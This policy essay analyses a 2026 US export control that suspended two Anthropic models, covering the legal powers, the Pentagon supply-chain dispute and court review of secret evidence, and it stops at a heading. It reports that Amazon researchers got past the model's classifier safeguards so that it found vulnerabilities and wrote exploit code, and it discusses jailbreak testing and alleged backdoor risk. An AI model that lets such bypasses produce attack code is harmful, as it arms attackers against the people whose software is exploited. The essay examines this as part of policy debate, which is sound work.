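On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce restored access for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the restriction on 30 June. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

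### The release on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations and pass requests about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 does not have this safeguard for hacking, and Anthropic released it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving its strongest hacking models to companies that defend important software.

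At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. Anthropic says the US government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). No law required that approval, so it gave the company little protection when officials changed their minds.

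### Amazon's warning and the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. It is unclear whether the government had asked for the tests, though *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had wanted Amazon's opinion of the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible.

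White House officials then asked the NSA to help review Amazon's findings. The agency replied that it believed someone could strip away Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official said that colleagues had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not describe the threat.

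Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross held calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to remove the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Officials wanted an answer that afternoon and may have treated his request for more time as a refusal.

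Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The ban covered the company's foreign employees, including any who had worked on the two models.

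Officials were openly angry with Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one official blamed the company's "recklessness". Another told Axios that people in the administration who had argued for giving the company a chance now felt betrayed. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His reaction does not prove that the dispute influenced Commerce, but it shows why a company in Anthropic's position would want written reasons from an official.

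### Two and a half weeks of negotiation

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later passed 100. Anthropic's engineers met Cairncross and Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

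On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

Parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Commerce's letter did not bar American citizens, but Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, and the Pentagon was still trying to shut the company out as a supplier.

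On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days. The government released the more dangerous version first, presumably because it knew who would be using it.

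The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began regaining access the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to find and fix security problems, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government when it detected malicious activity. Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump's executive order had ruled out a mandatory licence for new models.

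### The request to OpenAI

The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but without a letter. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied on 26 June but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The company called the limit a short-term step while it helped the administration work out a repeatable process for future releases.

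OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models within hours of failing to agree to a request. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's route (S&P Global, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, concluded in an interview with Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, that the supposedly voluntary scheme was mandatory in practice.

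### The legal instrument

Lutnick's letter of 12 June combined three powers. Under section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without public comment.

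The second power was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, so the department presumably needed section 4817 for a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons.

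Lutnick also relied on the deemed-export doctrine, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The combined effect, according to his letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic needed a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere.

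Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not have to. The four House members thought that section 4817 might require a multi-agency review and a public notice before the Commerce Department could class a model as an emerging technology. If they are right, the department used this power without following the required procedure.

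### Is using a hosted model an export?

Customers send Fable questions over the internet and get replies, but the model's parameters, or "weights", stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department had the power to stop these exchanges only if they count as exports.

BIS's own guidance suggests that the export rules do not cover remote access. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website when the law firm Mayer Brown discussed them in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

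A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under BIS's 2016 explanation, potential access to a technology does not release it. The government could answer that access gradually releases the technology because a rival can train its own model on thousands of Fable's replies. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The analogy is strong, although copying some of a model's abilities from its answers is probably now easier than reconstructing a large program.

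Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to advise the Justice Department, found a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If hacking tools are controlled items, a reply that helps someone build one might itself be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it could support a ban on all foreign use. Most replies have nothing to do with hacking, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models and did not mention particular replies.

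The government's legal case is strongest for the weights themselves, because a foreign employee who can handle them probably receives the technology. But a control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and it could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

The critics seem to have the better argument under the current rules. However, their distinction between possessing a model and using it has little to do with danger, because a hacker who can get Fable to write an attack does not need its weights. Reddie says officials are trying to apply a system for controlling things to capabilities. The rules also exempt software that anyone can already obtain, and open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions.

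One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the restriction a week later. In any case, federal law leaves courts little room to review export controls.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials described it as very serious. Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but gave no evidence. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk because none matched Mythos, and that any future model that matched it would have to go through the government first.

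In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the method had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. The government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic added that if regulators recalled every model with a fault like this, no company could release anything new.

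Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All the models tested could write the code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

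If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did nothing to keep those flaws from Chinese hackers, who could have found them with Kimi. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to get its models back, and the tests cover only the examples in Amazon's report. A bypass that exposes an easy flaw might also expose a hard one. To find out, testers would have to use the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the method did not unlock any such abilities but does not describe a test of this kind.

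The security specialists thought that even the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the best model in the world at this, and says that Fable was safe because its safeguards held that ability back. The specialists also warned, AP reported, that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one researcher who had seen Amazon's work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak.

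Anthropic and the specialists cannot both be entirely right about Mythos. On either view, though, the restriction would have prevented little harm.

The best case for the officials relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company had said that its underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, that universal jailbreaks would probably appear eventually and that the British institute had already made progress towards one. It had also released the model to a very large public. When officials learned that somebody had got past the safeguards within two days, and the NSA told them that the safeguards could be removed, they had reason to expect worse. They could not undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid as they could a temporary shutdown.

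This argument supports stopping Fable while engineers examined the fault. It does not explain why the government also stopped Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to get past and went only to selected partners. Suspected Chinese access would explain that better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not say which group or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the subject.

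The episode did improve the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### How far did classified evidence matter?

Most of the known evidence was not secret. Amazon, a private company, had reported on a product that anyone could buy. The NSA gave a technical opinion on that report, which it must have formed within about a day. The agency's classified benchmark for designating models played no known part, since the executive order that created it was ten days old and officials did not finish the accompanying framework until August.

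Kessler gave Congress a different account. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had called the White House.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement two weeks earlier that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have made the centre's view sound more favourable than it was. But if the centre thought well of the original safeguards, its work can hardly have been the reason for the restriction. The press accounts, in which Amazon's warning and the NSA's quick opinion persuaded the White House, fit the timing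 better.

Secret intelligence may still have mattered. If American agencies had evidence that a Chinese service was using Mythos, that would explain Lutnick's reference to military intelligence, the worldwide ban and the refusal to describe the threat to Anthropic. The refusal would also be justified, because an explanation could reveal how the agencies knew. However, the only public evidence for this is one unnamed source and a legal citation that Lutnick needed anyway to use that type of letter. The government also lifted the whole restriction after Anthropic improved a classifier and made some promises about cooperation, which would be an odd response to a Chinese intelligence operation unless officials had dealt with it separately.

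Little of the evidence was secret, but Anthropic still faced most of the disadvantages of a secret case. Officials described the evidence to the company only verbally, and nobody outside the government could compare the NSA's opinion with Amazon's findings. Amazon's report was technical work that Anthropic could have checked in an afternoon, as it later did, so the secrecy seems to have come more from haste and habit than from a need to protect a source.

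### What would a published standard have changed?

Reddie and Anthropic agree that no developer can currently build safeguards that nobody can bypass. A standard requiring them would have been useless, because every frontier model on the market would fail it. A workable standard would define how serious a bypass must be before the government acts.

Anthropic has proposed measuring this by scoring each bypass on four criteria, and is drafting the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column shows what the public accounts imply for the bypass Amazon found.

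| Criterion | The score is high if | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets well beyond what existing tools can do | Low in Anthropic's tests, high according to officials |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack | Low according to Anthropic, but the NSA reportedly thought the safeguards could come off |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn the result into an attack | No public evidence |
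| Discoverability | The method is widely known or easy to find | Amazon's researchers found it within two days |

With the scale, the two sides would have known which facts to look for on 12 June, but they would not have agreed on an answer because they disagreed about the facts. Testers could have measured the gain by giving Amazon's examples to rival models. Anthropic did this later, after its customers had lost the service.

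Published rules could also have answered several of the House members' questions in advance by telling developers how long they had to repair a fault, who could order a withdrawal and what would end it. The letter created considerable uncertainty for other businesses. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every internal tool that might send requests to Fable and to work out which of their foreign staff could use those tools. Politicians abroad began to ask whether their countries should depend on American models at all.

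The Commerce Department could have published a control even at short notice. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations for new technologies that do not yet have their own classification. The department could have used it to announce the technical features that worried it, so that OpenAI and Google could check their own models.

Anthropic's scale has weaknesses too. It compares a bypass with tools that are already available, so the standard would loosen whenever a stronger model came out. After several small improvements, the public could have access to abilities that would have caused alarm at the start. The companies drafting the scale would also benefit from a lenient one. A government version would need a fixed measure of danger as well as the comparison with available tools.

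Even with a standard, officials would sometimes need to act quickly. If a bypass let anyone shut down a bank, they could not wait for a hearing, and 90 minutes might be too long. McGuire did not know whether the June fault needed fixing within half a day, and he sympathised with officials who had to regulate something so new. But he thought companies needed a durable framework, and that publishing the government's classified evaluation standards would probably help. Otherwise, any developer with a strong enough model would expect a similar letter as soon as someone found a fault.

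In July Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should look harder at BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models.

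## Who can check a decision that rests on secret evidence?

A company that disputes a national security decision about its model can go to court, and American judges will usually check whether officials followed the law. They seldom question the officials' view of the danger, and they have not given companies a general right to read classified evidence. British and EU courts require more from the government. Congressional committees, inspectors general and auditors can read many secret files, but none of them can lift a restriction alone.

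### How far American judges defer

The US Navy refused Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base, a security clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and the majority thought that outsiders without expertise could not say how much risk of error the government should accept. It added that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on the president's authority over national security unless Congress tells them to.

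In Department of the Navy v. Egan, Egan wanted access to government secrets, which nobody has a right to. A company that wants to sell its own product has a stronger claim, but government lawyers cite the case in disputes well beyond security clearances.

*Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, concerned an employee whom the CIA dismissed after learning that he was gay. The law left dismissals to the director's judgement, so the employee could not argue that the decision was unreasonable, but the Supreme Court let him argue that it was unconstitutional. Companies that face a security order therefore tend to argue that the procedure was unfair or that they are being punished for their opinions.

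*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the most useful precedent on procedure. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range. On the advice of CFIUS, the committee of officials that reviews foreign investments, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and nobody told the company what the evidence was. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The judges did not give the company access to classified material, and they did not question Obama's finding that the purchase was a threat.

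The right in *Ralls* gives little protection if officials classify everything, but it would probably have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the main evidence was a technical report by Amazon. In 2011 a federal appeals court in the West went further and ruled that the Treasury should have considered giving Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets it had frozen, an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or showing that evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost that part of the case because the judges thought better procedure would not have changed the result.

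In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, but it relied on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the secret material. The government won because the public case was strong enough and the justices deferred to Congress's prediction of what China might do with data on about 170 million American users. Congress had debated and passed the law, which left a public record that an official writing to one company does not have.

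### Why export controls are harder to challenge

Because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review, a company that challenges one cannot ask a judge to decide whether officials considered the evidence and explained their decision. It can only claim that they violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, and it has no automatic right to the record they relied on.

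Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried to show the latter after the Commerce Department put one of its subsidiaries on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. The judges said that an ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough and that the agency must have disregarded a clear command from Congress. Four House members argue that Commerce skipped a required review before its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. That argument might meet the test if the statute is clear enough. A company can also appeal within the department, but the appeal goes to the bureau that enforces the controls.

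Courts normally review an agency's decision only when it has legal consequences, and an NSA designation under the June order does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything. A developer would probably have to wait until another agency used the designation against it before a court would review it.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon used different laws to exclude Anthropic as a supplier, and the company has had more success challenging that decision in court. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

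On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", though he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the exclusion. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts.

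Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". That evidence was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated after the announcements it was supposed to justify. Anthropic did not see the papers behind the formal decision until it sued.

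Michael had warned that Claude might contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation. Lin looked for a technical explanation of how the company could do this and found none. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust, partly through its statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech.

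The statute in the California case, section 3252 of title 10, also required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. She also noted that officials had not behaved as if Anthropic were dangerous. Michael told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 4 March that they were "very close" to a contract, and by April the government was discussing joint work on Mythos.

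The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government show classified evidence to the judges alone. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The table compares Lin's findings with the appeal court's, as explained in the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

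| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the statute concerns sabotage by "an adversary" | No, it is enough that the supplier could "manipulate" the product |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, because it trains the model and could in theory supply updates |
| Could Hegseth act before hearing the company? | No, the government had not shown any urgency | Yes, because the war with Iran began within days |
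| Did he act because of its public statements? | Yes | No, he acted because the contract talks had failed |

The disagreement about hostility comes from the wording of the statutes. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the 2018 act covers "any person", and the majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a republished news report.

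The courts disagreed about urgency and motive because the D.C. Circuit was willing to accept much weaker evidence from a defence secretary in wartime than Lin was, not because of the wording. Lin had the stronger argument on urgency, since the Pentagon had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best reason to side with the appeal court. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk in battle even if it does not intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the public. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid every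 defence contractor to deal with Anthropic, as Hegseth's announcement did.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported Anthropic. They said officials should identify a specific threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and write down their reasons before acting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

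The administration opposed the rehearing request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thought one likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion under the 2018 act as binding until the judges decide, even though Lin's injunction blocks the other exclusion.

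The lawsuits forced the Pentagon to produce its reasons, which filled four pages. The Commerce Department would not automatically have had to do the same for its June letter, because export controls are exempt from the ordinary rules on agency records. Secrecy could have protected the Pentagon too, because Section 3252 restricts review by the courts and the Government Accountability Office when officials limit disclosure of a decision. However, an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that Anthropic had several ways around that restriction.

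### Britain's closed hearings

A British minister can ask a judge to hear part of a civil case without the other side present. Parliament created such hearings for immigration appeals in 1997 and extended them to the main civil courts in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, represents the excluded party in the closed part. The advocate can challenge the secret evidence and press for more disclosure, but after reading the evidence needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the client. If the client has an innocent explanation for something in the file, the advocate may never hear it. In December 2011 most special advocates then practising told the government that the procedure was inherently unfair.

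Judges have reduced this problem by requiring the government to give the excluded party a summary, or "gist". In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet, must know enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. The right is weaker when less is at stake. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, was not entitled to a gist in his discrimination claim.

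Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, was in a position closer to Anthropic's. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with it because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2013 because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk, and had not let the bank respond first. The justices also read a secret lower-court judgment at the government's request, but Lord Neuberger, the Supreme Court's president, wrote that it made no difference to the outcome. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about unequal treatment in June, since it had found in tests that rival models could do what Fable did.

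### The European rule that the accused must be able to answer

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade fighting an EU order that froze his assets. The EU had acted because the United Nations Security Council had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the order in 2008 because nobody had told him what the evidence was. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept his assets frozen.

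In its second *Kadi* judgment, of July 2013, the Court ruled that an authority must give reasons specific enough to answer, consider the reply, and be able to prove at least one reason that justifies the measure. If the authority refuses to disclose evidence on security grounds, the judges can read the evidence and decide whether the refusal is justified. If the refusal is not justified and the authority still keeps the evidence from the accused, the judges must ignore that evidence. If the refusal is justified, they can consider a summary and take into account that the accused could not reply in full. The Court found that one allegation against Kadi was too vague and that the Commission had produced no evidence for the others.

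The Commission could not produce the UN's evidence because it had never received it. A European regulator that restricted an AI model because of a warning from American intelligence could face the same problem, since it would have to defend a judgement based on evidence it might not be allowed to see.

### Congress, inspectors and auditors

The House and Senate intelligence committees question the agencies in closed session, and by law the executive branch must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can demand documents, cut budgets and propose laws, but members cannot freely repeat what they learn. When Senator Warner said in public what the NSA director had told him about Mythos, an unnamed official gave a milder version, and outsiders could not check either account. A ruling that an American company's model is dangerous is closer to regulation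 than to spying, so officials might argue that they need not report it to these committees.

Hegseth notified Congress when he excluded Anthropic, but Lin found that his letters did not describe the milder measures he had considered, so they gave committee members little help in judging his decision. Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House and coordinate with it when Congress asks about their work, according to a news summary published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. That could discourage an AI company with government contracts from taking a complaint to a committee. In January 2027, the Democrats will gain the committee chairs and with them the power to issue subpoenas.

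The NSA's inspector general works inside the agency and can read classified files, interview staff and report serious problems to Congress. The inspector general could check, without publishing any test questions, whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently. But the president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

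The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has staff with clearances, but its access to intelligence has been disputed for decades. Under a 2011 directive, the intelligence agencies must cooperate with GAO auditors but may withhold some information about sources and methods.

Hickok criticised Executive Order 14409 for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving the GAO no role. She compared the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria or keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. She argued that smaller companies and researchers will never learn how consistently the NSA applies its threshold.

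The criticism is right about reporting. A yearly count of the models tested and designated would be of almost no use to a hacker, and the order does not require even that. The GAO's absence from the order matters less, because a congressional committee can request an audit anyway. Hickok also wrote that nobody could obtain information through freedom of information requests. That turned out to be slightly too strong, since Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced some heavily redacted records. Requests for the tests themselves would be less successful, because freedom of information law exempts classified records and a 1959 statute separately protects information about the NSA's activities.

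### The case for leaving it to the agencies

Officials have good reasons to resist disclosure. A detail that looks harmless can reveal to a foreign service which of its systems the NSA has entered, especially when combined with other details. The information may also belong to an ally. In 2010 a British court published seven paragraphs about American intelligence on Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantanamo detainee who said he had been tortured. The White House objected and warned of harm to intelligence sharing. The episode was one reason Parliament extended closed hearings in 2013.

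Judges are also poorly placed to decide how much danger is acceptable. They see one case at a time, rarely have technical training, and cannot repair the damage if they release a dangerous model by mistake. A judge's mistake may disable a hospital's computers, which is worse than the money a company loses when an agency is wrong. The D.C. Circuit weighed the harms in roughly this way in April.

These are strong arguments against publishing evidence, but they do not rule out letting some people outside the agency read it. A judge or a cleared lawyer can read a secret file without telling a foreign government what it contains. Anthropic already held a top secret facility clearance when the dispute began, after 18 months of vetting, so officials could probably have shown some of its staff a classified case.

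A judge can also notice that a memorandum was written after the decision, or that it gives no technical basis for its main claim, without deciding how dangerous the model is. Lin found both faults without questioning the Pentagon's knowledge of war. The agencies benefit from such checks too, as the CIA's own review of the 2016 election assessment found.

A more serious problem with relying on the courts is that they are slow. The D.C. Circuit fast-tracked Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and still took 200 days from the first filing to its ruling, whereas the Commerce Department's restriction on Fable lasted 18 days.

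## What does the history of encryption show about intelligence agencies as regulators?

Since the 1970s, the NSA has influenced the encryption that banks, companies and the public use, so it has dealt with civilian technology for much longer than it has worked on AI models. Its record is mixed. The agency secretly helped make one encryption standard harder to attack, and leaked documents suggest it planted a weakness in another. Outsiders took more than a decade to learn about the help, and about seven years to find strong evidence of the planted weakness. In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption, and the agency reportedly asked them to pause the research.

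### One agency with two jobs

The NSA's two jobs, breaking foreign codes and protecting the government's own communications, conflict because friends and enemies use the same software. A flaw in Windows that may let the agency into a foreign ministry's computers also lets foreign hackers into an American hospital's. If the NSA reports the flaw to Microsoft, the hospital can install a fix, but the agency loses its access to the ministry.

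The NSA spends heavily on codebreaking. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the cryptography researcher alinush cites a 2013 NSA budget of $10.3 billion, including $1 billion for "cryptanalysis and exploitation services". The agency is also a customer of the AI companies. By mid-2025, every American intelligence agency was using their models, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

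A good argument for having one agency both break codes and protect communications is that people who spend their careers breaking codes know which designs will fail. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's files in 2013, a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive staff to a separate agency. Obama did not do so, and in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive staff more closely.

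### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

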